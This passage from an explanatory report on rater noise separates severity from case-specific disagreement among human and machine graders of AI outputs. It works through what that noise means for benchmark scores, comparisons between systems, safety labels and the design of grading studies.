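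This fall could come from chance in which sentences workers drew, so it does not show that busier workers share a standard. Half of the sentences were written to be plausible, but a worker who labelled ten might have drawn seven plausible ones and would then look lenient without making a mistake. Chance alone gives workers' averages a standard deviation of √(0.25 / 10), or 0.16, with ten sentences each, and 0.05 with a hundred. The published level noise therefore reflects both how severe workers were and which sentences they drew. A statistical model with a term for each sentence could separate the two, because every sentence had five raters.

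### Experts grading emotional support

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had two clinically trained raters grade 60 replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to people venting or asking for advice on Reddit. The raters looked for nine behaviours and scored the strength of each one they found. The researchers combined these scores into three qualities: soothing the poster, reframing the situation, and endorsing the poster's view of it. Two machine graders, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, applied the same criteria.

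| Quality | Weighted kappa between the two experts | 95% interval | Each machine grader with the experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.90 | 0.67 and 0.72 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.39 to 0.85 | 0.71 and 0.65 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.04 to 0.64 | 0.63 and 0.65 |

Endorsement may be hard to judge because a reply can use the same warm tone to comfort someone and to agree with their account of a quarrel. But the intervals are so wide that even the order of the three qualities is uncertain.

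Both experts graded all 60 replies, so their scores could be used to separate level noise from pattern noise. The published kappas do not separate them, because weighted kappa falls both when one expert scores everything higher and when the two react differently to particular replies. With only two experts, an estimate of level noise would also depend on a single difference, the one between their average scores.

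On endorsement, the machine graders agreed with the experts' average better than the experts agreed with each other. Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the machines are better judges, because an average contains less noise than one person's score. If kappa behaves like a correlation, we would expect a third expert of the same kind to score 0.40 / √((1 + 0.40) / 2), or 0.48, against the average of the first two. The machines scored higher, at 0.63 and 0.65. But sixty replies are too few to settle whether the machines are better than a third expert, who would score 0.71 if the experts' true agreement were at the top of its interval.

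The researchers also asked 94 members of the public to grade three replies each. Agreement between individuals was poor, with intraclass correlations of 0.29 for soothing, 0.27 for reframing and 0.08 for endorsing. By majority vote, they missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. The three replies each person graded all answered the same post, so this design cannot distinguish someone who is harsh in general from someone who disliked the replies to that post.

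There is little more evidence from physicians outside HealthBench. In MedHELM, the intraclass correlation between the clinicians and a jury of language models was 0.47, slightly higher than the 0.43 between the clinicians themselves. The jury therefore agreed with the clinicians on the order of answers about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. Bedi and colleagues had removed differences in severity, so the figures don't show whether the jury was harsher or more lenient than the clinicians.

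The drug-discovery researchers had very different standards for staying within scope, which suggests that severity can also matter more on some criteria than on others. So of the results here, only the commonsense labels directly support the HealthBench split, and their raters were not experts in any profession.

### Seven language models scoring the same texts

Language models can score thousands of cases cheaply, so a crossed design is much easier with them than with physicians. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, gave models from seven companies the same 1,946 transcripts of executives answering analysts' questions about earnings. Each model followed the same instructions and scored each transcript on thirteen measures, such as sentiment and uncertainty. The researchers then split the variance in scores into components, using the method from the opening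 worked example.

| Measure | Texts | Models (level noise) | Models' reactions to particular texts (pattern noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all thirteen | 34.4% | 33.4% | 32.2% |
| Sentiment | 74% | about 11% | about 15% |
| Uncertainty | about 21% | about 63% | about 16% |
| Integrity | 13% | about 58% | about 29% |
| Ratio of specific words | 4% | about 68% | about 28% |

The approximate figures are recalculated from the reliability coefficients that Boustanifar and Mansouri report.

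On average, about a third of the variance came from differences between the texts. Level noise made up 51 percent of the remaining variance (33.4 / 65.6), compared with 4 percent in HealthBench. HealthBench's yes-or-no format probably explains only part of this gap, because severity accounted for 12 percent of the noise even in the physicians' estimated impressions. The texts and tasks also differ, and seven models is a small sample for estimating how much models in general vary in severity.

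Some of the disagreement came from how the models defined a quality. In a November 2024 call, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model and Alibaba's model, Qwen, both mentioned the tariffs, but OpenAI's gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75 and Qwen gave it 0. Qwen and Anthropic's model gave a score of 0 to more than 99 percent of the calls, while the other five models scored 12 to 42 percent of them above 0. Boustanifar and Mansouri left Qwen and Anthropic's model out of the analysis of political risk, so the averages in the table understate how much the models disagreed.

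The models disagreed even when given a precise rule, partly because they did not apply it accurately. For the ratio of specific words, each model had to count items such as names, dates and sums of money, then divide by the length of the text. The median count ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's, and some models estimated the length at a tenth of its true value. When the researchers substituted the correct length, the average rank correlation between models rose from 0.23 to 0.47.

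The researchers also could not use the models' stated confidence to find the doubtful scores. The average correlation between two models' scores was 0.52 overall and 0.48 when both models' confidence ratings were at least as high as usual.

The seven models were inexpensive ones available in November 2025. Boustanifar and Mansouri repeated three measures on 250 calls with September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google. The correlation between the two companies' models rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the ratio of specific words and from 0.68 to 0.73 for how clearly managers answered. For sentiment, it barely changed from 0.91. These correlations do not measure differences in severity, so they do not show whether the newer models' average scores have moved closer together.

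### Severity and pattern in ratings of hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol measured machine graders against a much larger human panel. In their data, 11,143 people had rated 50,070 social media comments on ten items, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. They fixed the comments' scores and the items' difficulty at the values estimated from the human ratings, then used the Rasch model to place each language model's severity on the human scale. A severe rater here gives low scores for hatefulness.

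All nine models in the main analysis were less severe than the median person. GPT-5.4 was closest to the human median, at −0.18 logits, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest, at −1.27. The difference of 1.09 logits means Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's.

The researchers also had 33 models rate 70 of the comments. One model was available through two services and counted twice, for a total of 34 raters. Severity had a correlation of 0.52 with a general index of capability, so more capable models tended to be less likely to condemn a comment. Capability accounts for only about 27 percent of the variation in severity (0.52²), and models from the same company could differ widely. Several of the 34 were versions of one another, so they are not 34 independent observations.

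Two further analyses looked for pattern noise that recurs from comment to comment:

- **Model and item.** Thirty of the 90 pairings of model and item departed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. All nine models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than expected, but most were slower to call a comment dehumanising, violent or genocidal. In one comment about violence against disabled people, 75 percent of human raters saw a call for genocide, compared with one of the nine models.
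- **Model and target.** Of 126 pairings of model and target group, 82 were significant. Every model was quicker to find hatefulness in comments about Muslims than its overall severity predicted, and the models were generally slower with comments about gay people.

The second analysis used up to 5,990 comments instead of 70, so it could detect much smaller effects. Its higher proportion therefore does not mean that the target matters more than the item.

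Because these habits recur, an analyst can correct for them. Sachdeva and Boudol had only one rating from each model for each comment, so they could not tell how much of the remaining pattern noise would also recur. People wrote all the comments, so the same models might show other habits when grading AI outputs.

### How instructions change a machine grader's severity

A machine grader's severity can change with how the items are presented. When Sachdeva and Boudol asked about the items one at a time instead of all together, the severity of MiniMax M2.5 fell from −0.40 to −1.03 logits. Reversing the order of the items made the four least capable of the nine models significantly more severe.

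*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such effects can be, using a university computer vision exam taken by 570 students. Twenty human graders worked in ten fixed pairs, and both members of a pair marked the same students independently. Because the pairs shared no students, this design can compare severity within a pair but not between pairs. The two graders' totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35, ranging from 0.85 to 3.55 depending on the pair.

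The researchers then added a short preamble that told machine graders to be harsh, to award the minimum defensible score, and never to give partial credit if the code did not run correctly. GPT-5.5's average error, measured against the mean of the two human totals, rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points. Among 17 models with publicly available weights, 14 had errors of at least 8 points, and three of these gave almost every student zero. Changing "harsh" to "fair" made little difference as long as the instructions about withholding credit remained.

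The same preamble improved seven of the 17 models on a machine learning exam. Most of the models had been too generous on that exam, so the harsh instructions cancelled part of their error. One large model had been giving 9.5 points too many on a scale of about 65. Because the added harshness offsets the existing generosity, a developer who looked only at the size of the error might wrongly conclude that such a grader had resisted the preamble or even got better.

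Training on human marks reduced the problem. After the researchers fine-tuned five small models on about 3,900 graded examples from the two exams, harsh preambles changed their average error by at most 0.32 points.

### What agreement with a human consensus leaves out

Developers often choose a machine grader by its correlation with the average human score. Suppose two machine graders give the same scores as Raters A and B in the opening worked example, and the human averages for the four responses are 3, 5, 6 and 8.

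| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Mean | Correlation with human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.5 | |
| Machine A | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 6.5 | 0.83 |
| Machine B | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 0.82 |

The two machines have similar correlations with the human average, but they are not interchangeable. A scores a point higher than B on average, and the correlations don't show this because adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. The machines also differ on particular responses. A scores Response 3 three points above Response 2, while B scores it three points below. Both correlate well with the human average because they score Response 4 above Response 1, as the humans do, but their correlation with each other is only 0.37.

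*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found large differences in severity among 11 machine graders of student essays. Their correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores were up to 219 points apart on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so where a machine grader's scores will fall on the scale cannot be predicted from a correlation of about 0.5. The standard deviation of their severity was roughly 8 to 15 times what the gap between two trained human raters implied, though that benchmark is weak because two people may happen to have similar standards.

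Measures that compare the actual scores do detect a shift in severity, but they combine it with every other kind of disagreement. They also need a suitable standard of comparison. In the computer vision exam, the best machine grader's error was 1.64 points, compared with 2.61 points between two human graders. But the researchers measured the machine's error against the mean of two human graders, which is less noisy than a single grader's score. If graders' errors are independent and similar in size, a third human grader would differ from that mean by about 2.61 × √0.75, or 2.26 points. The machine's error is still about 0.62 points smaller, close to the 0.54-point advantage over a human grader that Habibullah and colleagues found in a direct test.

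Agreement among machine graders can also hide a shared bias. Sachdeva and Boudol's nine models agreed with one another more than people did on nine of the ten items. On the general question of whether a comment was hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 among the models and 0.66 among the people. Yet every model was readier to condemn comments on this question than its overall severity predicted. A noise audit of the nine models would have found little noise on this question and missed their shared shift.

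### What repeated runs can reduce

A language model can give different scores when it grades the same response twice, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Averaging several runs reduces this occasion noise, but severity and stable pattern noise remain, as they do when one person judges a case repeatedly. With the noise estimated in the opening worked example, 20 runs would reduce the total squared noise from 3.00 to 2.05, and more runs could not bring it below 2.00. Boustanifar and Mansouri set their models to choose the most probable word every time, which leaves little occasion noise, and the models still disagreed widely.

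Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, tried to measure how well people collaborate in a group chat. For each message, Google's Gemini 3.0 rated the person's skill 20 times, and the researchers kept the most frequent rating. They then fitted an equation that uses these ratings to predict the scores human experts gave to whole conversations. The equation can correct a machine grader that is always too harsh or uses too little of the scale, but not one that reacts unusually to a particular conversation.

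The rule for combining runs can also create a systematic error. Globerson and colleagues recorded "no evidence" for a message if even one of the 20 runs gave that answer. If a model gives that answer by chance in 5 percent of runs, it will give it at least once in 20 runs 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The fitted equation may correct some of this error, but a developer who used the rule alone would discard most of the usable messages at that rate.

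Averaging different models can also reduce level noise and stable pattern noise. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's study, the average of seven models had a reliability of 0.84 for ranking the texts, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.72 for the scores themselves. For uncertainty, the figures were 0.90 and 0.65. Differences in severity between the models lowered only the reliability of the scores, not of the rankings, because all seven models scored every text.

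These gains depend on the models making different errors. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. Human experts had rated the same lessons from video, and the researchers had estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year. The models' ratings were more closely related to one another than to the experts'. Keeping only the ratings on which three models agreed often weakened the ratings' match with pupils' learning.

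Hardy and Kim then divided the variation in the models' errors by source, measuring each error as the squared gap between the standardised rating and the estimate of learning. The choice of model accounted for 7 percent and the prompt for 2 percent. The combination of model, aspect and lesson accounted for 19 percent, and the combination of model, prompt and lesson for 14 percent. These are not shares of level noise and pattern noise, because standardising can remove differences in severity and squaring treats scores that are too high the same as scores that are too low. They still suggest that a developer would gain little by switching to another model or rewording the prompt.

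When the researchers kept the direction of each error, the combination of aspect and lesson explained much more of the variation, so the models tended to be wrong in the same direction about the same lesson. A whole year's learning is a crude test of ratings based on part of one lesson, and even an excellent judge would match it poorly. But any errors the models share are bias in the error equation, and averaging more models will not remove them.

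## Which kind of noise distorts a score, a comparison or a training label

The right remedy for noise depends on how the grades will be used. In HealthBench, differences in physicians' severity, or level noise, make up only about 4 percent of the squared noise in a single mark. But averaging thousands of marks into a benchmark score removes most of the pattern noise and hardly any of the level noise. Level noise can then cause most of the error in the score, so correcting for severity can still be worthwhile.

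### The error in an average score

Suppose several raters each grade the same fixed set of cases, and a developer reports the average of all their marks as the score. The error of this score is its distance from the average that a very large panel of similar raters would give. This error does not include bias that the whole pool of raters shares.

Grading more cases does not reduce the error from a rater's severity, but the rater's reactions to particular cases partly cancel. Adding raters reduces both kinds of noise:

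error variance = level noise² / raters + pattern noise² / (raters × cases)

The HealthBench marks that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed imply 0.0043 for level noise squared and about 0.106 for pattern noise squared. The square root of each term is its standard error, here in percentage points of criteria met.

| Marks in the average | Error from severity | Error from pattern noise |
|---|---|---|
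| One rater, one case | 6.6 | 32.6 |
| One rater, 25 cases | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Five raters, 1,000 cases each | 2.9 | 0.5 |

Pattern noise is about five times as large as level noise in a single mark, but when five raters each mark the same 1,000 cases, level noise in the overall average is about six times as large as pattern noise. The two are equal at about 25 cases per rater (the ratio of their variances, 0.106 / 0.0043), however many raters there are. HealthBench's 186 physicians gave an average of 327 marks each. If they had shared the work equally, level noise would have added about 0.5 points of error to the overall average and pattern noise about 0.1.

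The same reversal happens with machine graders. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five language models grade their own and one another's answers on MT-Bench, an 80-question chatbot test. For GPT-5.2's answers, the variance was 0.34 between the graders' averages and 0.56 in the residual, which includes pattern noise. Averaging one grader's scores over the 80 questions leaves the 0.34 unchanged but reduces the 0.56 to 0.007.

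The formula assumes that a rater's reactions to different cases are independent. This fails if a physician is always strict about one criterion, because that physician's errors on all cases with that criterion then go in the same direction. Suppose such habits account for a tenth of the square of HealthBench's pattern noise, and the 1,000 cases are spread evenly over the 34 criteria. Errors from these habits cancel only across criteria, so the total error from pattern noise is 0.9 points instead of 0.5. In a benchmark with a single criterion, they would not cancel and would add 4.6 points.

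### Comparing two AI systems

Rater severity cancels out of a comparison between two chatbots if the same raters grade both in the same proportions. Comparisons over time often break this condition. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recordings of an AI agent interviewing job applicants, which reviewers had scored between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked alone until late May, when a second joined who scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower. By 10 August the second reviewer was scoring 43 percent of a batch, which lowered its average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations. Raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, so the firm could easily have concluded that months of engineering work had achieved nothing. Adjusted for the reviewers, the scores rose by 0.102 a month. The first reviewer's scores, which need no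 adjustment, rose by 0.124.

Even when the same raters grade both chatbots, one kind of pattern noise remains. A rater may have a lasting taste for one chatbot's style, such as its warmth or its habit of using lists. This is the rater-by-system interaction, where "system" means the AI system under test. It affects every answer from that chatbot, so more prompts do not reduce it:

error variance of the difference = 2 × [rater-by-system noise² / raters + remaining pattern noise² / (raters × prompts)]

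The 2 appears because each chatbot's average has its own error. Suppose the rater-by-system part is 0.001, which is less than 1 percent of the square of HealthBench's pattern noise. This value is invented because the published analysis does not separate the marks by AI system.

| Design | Error from taste for a system | Error from remaining pattern noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 raters, 1,000 prompts each | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
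| 5 raters, 10,000 prompts each | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 20 raters, 250 prompts each | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Using ten times as many prompts barely improves the comparison, while spreading the original number of marks over 20 raters nearly halves the error. If five raters graded one chatbot and five others graded the second, differences in severity would no longer cancel out, and the total in the first row would be 4.6 points.

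Real interactions can be much larger than this invented one. The table below shows the average MT-Bench scores, out of 10, that Zhu and colleagues' five graders gave two of the models.

| Grader | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.39 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 6.09 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 5.99 | 2.69 |
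| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 7.16 | 2.72 |

If the graders differed only in severity, the gap would be about the same in every row. A new calculation from all 25 averages (five graders and five models) gives about 0.34 for level noise squared and 0.33 for the rater-by-system interaction. Using the same grader for both models would therefore remove only about half the variance between graders. With one grader, the difference between two models would still have a standard error of about 0.8 points (the square root of 2 × 0.33). By comparison, the panel's averages for the top three models were within 0.14 points of one another. Much of the interaction comes from the two weaker graders, since the other three graders' gaps were all between 2.11 and 2.72.

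Some of these tastes favor the grading model's own work. A second benchmark used simulated therapy sessions, scored from 1 to 5. Claude scored its own sessions 0.41 points above the panel's average and every other model's sessions below that average.

Checking only a machine grader's average severity can miss harshness or leniency toward particular systems. In *PsychAgent* (2026), a study of AI counsellors, a machine grader gave scores that were on average only 0.022 points lower than one human rater's. But it scored one counsellor, TheraMind, 0.170 points lower than the human did, and two others slightly higher.

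Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the interaction on a larger scale, with 42 AI systems (14 language models, each with three sets of instructions) and nine machine graders. For a single grader and an unlimited number of questions, reliability cannot exceed:

variance between systems / (variance between systems + rater-by-system noise²)

For MT-Bench questions, this ceiling was 0.60 with all nine graders in the pool and 0.80 with only the six current ones. Anand also estimated that the smallest difference one grader could reliably detect was 0.63 points on a scale from 0 to 5 with 30 questions, and 0.54 with the full 80. Seventeen published improvements on MT-Bench had a median of 0.17 on the same scale, and all were below 0.54. The improvements may still be real. The threshold comes from the nine-grader pool, which includes a deliberately weak model, and from general grading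 instructions instead of MT-Bench's own.

The ceiling also depends on which systems are compared, because its formula includes the variance between systems. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts agreed less when the systems they compared were close in quality. A panel that reliably separates a good chatbot from a poor one may be unable to rank two good ones.

Asking graders a different question can shrink the interaction. When Anand's graders chose between a system's answer and one from a fixed baseline model, instead of scoring each answer alone, the ceiling rose to 0.986. The test included only 11 systems, but the lower end of the confidence interval was still 0.934. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, but showing each pair in both orders balances out this bias.

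### Single labels for training and safety

A single label contains all of its pattern noise, because there are no other cases to average over. This matters when a developer needs to decide whether one answer about a drug overdose is safe to show, or trains a model on labels that each come from one person.

The reliability of a label, which is its ICC for cases, rises with the number of raters:

reliability = variance between cases / (variance between cases + system noise² / raters)

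For HealthBench, the variance between cases is about 0.071 and system noise squared is 0.110.

| Physicians per case | Reliability | Reliability with severity perfectly removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Even a perfect correction for severity would hardly improve reliability here, but adding a second physician would improve it a great deal. Seven physicians would be enough to bring it above 0.80.

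For a safety decision, the benefit of a panel is easier to see in the error rate. Suppose 80 percent of physicians would call an answer unsafe. One physician chosen at random would pass it 20 percent of the time, while a majority of five judging independently would pass it about 6 percent of the time.

A safety benchmark can produce an accurate overall score without reliably identifying which answers are unsafe. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three machine graders repeatedly classify 141 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe, with different instructions. The graders called about 94 percent of the answers safe and were unanimous on most of them. But the pairing of grader and answer accounted for 44 percent of the total variance, because the graders disagreed about which borderline answers were unsafe. This matters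 little for the overall rate of safe answers, but a company that wants to block the unsafe ones needs more than one grader for the borderline cases.

Training labels can be less reliable than the physicians' marks. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) asked members of the public to score pairs of chatbot answers from 1 to 100, as developers do when they train models on human preferences. The reliability of one person's scores was 0.24 for written answers and 0.31 for spoken ones. With about nine people per answer, reliability rose to 0.74 and 0.81. Differences in severity count as error in these figures, so they somewhat understate how well people agree on which of two answers is better.

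A model that learns from thousands of labels can average out some of the noise, much as a benchmark score does. If a distracted rater mislabels a few answers, the model is unlikely to learn a pattern from those mistakes. But if one rater labels a third of the data and always prefers a confident tone, the model can learn to treat that tone as quality. A developer with a fixed budget for labels should therefore spread the labels over many raters, even if each answer gets only one label.

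### How to design a grading study

For an average score, it is often better to hire more raters than to ask the same raters for more marks. Suppose a developer can afford 5,000 marks on a fixed set of 1,000 cases, five per case. With HealthBench's noise and an even, random division of the work, the error of the average would be:

| Raters | Marks per rater | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
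| 5 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 250 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 25 | 0.7 |

Each new rater needs training, so 20 or 50 raters may be the practical choice. Adding raters beyond 200 gains little, because pattern noise alone contributes 0.5 points.

Researchers disagree on how many raters each case needs. Riley and colleagues recommend one, so that the budget covers as many different cases as possible. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that some comparisons need 40 to 100 raters per case.

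Much of the disagreement over how many raters each case needs comes from different aims. One mark per case suits a developer who wants an average that holds for new cases, because cases differ and this covers as many of them as possible. With 20 raters and 5,000 marks in total, the standard error of that average would be about 1.6 points for 5,000 cases marked once and 1.8 points for 1,000 cases marked five times. Three to five raters per case let an analyst measure how much raters disagree and adjust for how severe each one is. The figures of 40 to 100 raters come from a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety, and apply mainly to measures of how well a model reproduces the whole spread of people's opinions. For majority votes on toxic comments, one rater per comment was enough.

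A developer who gives most cases one rater should still give some cases two or more. An analyst needs these shared cases to measure pattern noise and, unless cases were assigned at random, to compare raters' severity. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and having at least one rater work on all the batches. A single machine grader with one set of instructions shares no cases with another grader, so its errors become part of the apparent differences between answers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that no statistic computed from its marks can separate these errors from the real differences.

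If the marks are yes or no, the correction needs many shared cases. With HealthBench's values, the true difference in severity between two physicians has a standard deviation of 9.3 percentage points. An estimate of that difference from 25 shared cases has a standard error of 9.2 points, so subtracting the estimate would replace the original error with one about as large. With 200 shared cases, the standard error falls to 3.3 points and the correction becomes worthwhile.

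Even a precise correction may apply only to the mix of criteria used to estimate it. In Zhang and Esposito's data, the second reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than the first on delays in the agent's replies, but only 0.13 harsher on the structure of the conversation. A firm that applied the same correction to every criterion could send its engineers to fix the wrong fault.

In a comparison, every rater should grade the same share of each system's answers, but need not grade every answer. Zhu and colleagues assigned their five machine graders in rotation, so each answer had one grader and each grader graded a fifth of the answers. In simulations with five gradings per question, they counted how often each method ranked a different model first than the full panel did.

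| Method | Different model first |
|---|---|
| One grader for everything | 51% |
| A random grader for each answer | 33% |
| All five graders on one answer per question | 27% |
| Rotation over five answers per question | 20% |

Rotation did better than having all five graders score the same answer because it also averaged over five of the model's attempts at each question. The simulations treat the full panel as correct, so they leave out any error from the choice of those five graders.

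Raters should also judge a small set of cases twice, to show whether a second reading by the same rater could replace a second rater. Repeated machine grades need to be checked for stored answers, because some services return a saved answer when they receive the same request again. In Anand's study, 99.8 percent of the repeats were exact copies at first, which made the graders look perfectly consistent.

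### What benchmarks report now

Few benchmarks publish enough information for a reader to work out these errors. Messing surveyed 13 well-known benchmarks and studies that use language models to label text. Four fully reported a margin of error, but those margins covered only the sampling of test items or votes. None accounted for interactions, such as a grader's reaction to particular answers. In Anand's review of 227 papers that used machine graders to compare AI systems, 91 percent named the grader, about 46 percent gave any measure of uncertainty, and 20 percent stated whether they had repeated the evaluation.

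A margin of error that ignores differences between raters can be far too narrow. Suppose five physicians each mark the same 1,000 HealthBench cases, and an analyst treats the 5,000 marks as independent. The 95 percent margin would be about plus or minus 1.2 percentage points. The actual standard error is 3.0 points, so the interval would contain the large panel's average only about 31 percent of the time. Adding cases would narrow the interval without reducing the error from the physicians' severity, so the interval would miss that average even more often.

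Messing found the same problem in real evaluations. Ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true value 80 percent of the time in the safety test, and only 49 percent of the time for ratings of political ideology. Messing's alternative, "total evaluation error", adds the variance from instructions, repeated runs and interactions to the usual sampling error. In the safety test, using three graders and three versions of the instructions instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost. The full experiment cost 120 times as much as the basic design and reduced the standard error by only another 3 percent.

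Messing's error formula treats the grader as a deliberate choice rather than a random draw, so its margin of error excludes differences in severity between graders. Messing advises developers to report separately how much the result depends on the choice of grader. Excluding severity is reasonable if everyone will always use the same grader, but a reader who wants to know what other equally qualified graders would have said needs a margin that includes it.

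A developer can estimate the noise components from a pilot study before paying for the full one. Messing suggests at least 30 items, three versions of the instructions and five repeats for a machine grader, or about 450 gradings, with at least two graders on part of the set. A pilot this small gives only a rough estimate of level noise. Even with five raters who each judge many cases, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

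The most useful report gives the noise components along with the score. For example, it might state that responses met 77 percent of criteria, that five physicians each marked 1,000 cases, and that level noise was 6.6 points and pattern noise 32.6. A reader could work out that the average has a standard error of 3.0 points, that 20 physicians would have halved that error, and that a single mark from this panel on an answer is a poor guide to whether that answer is safe.
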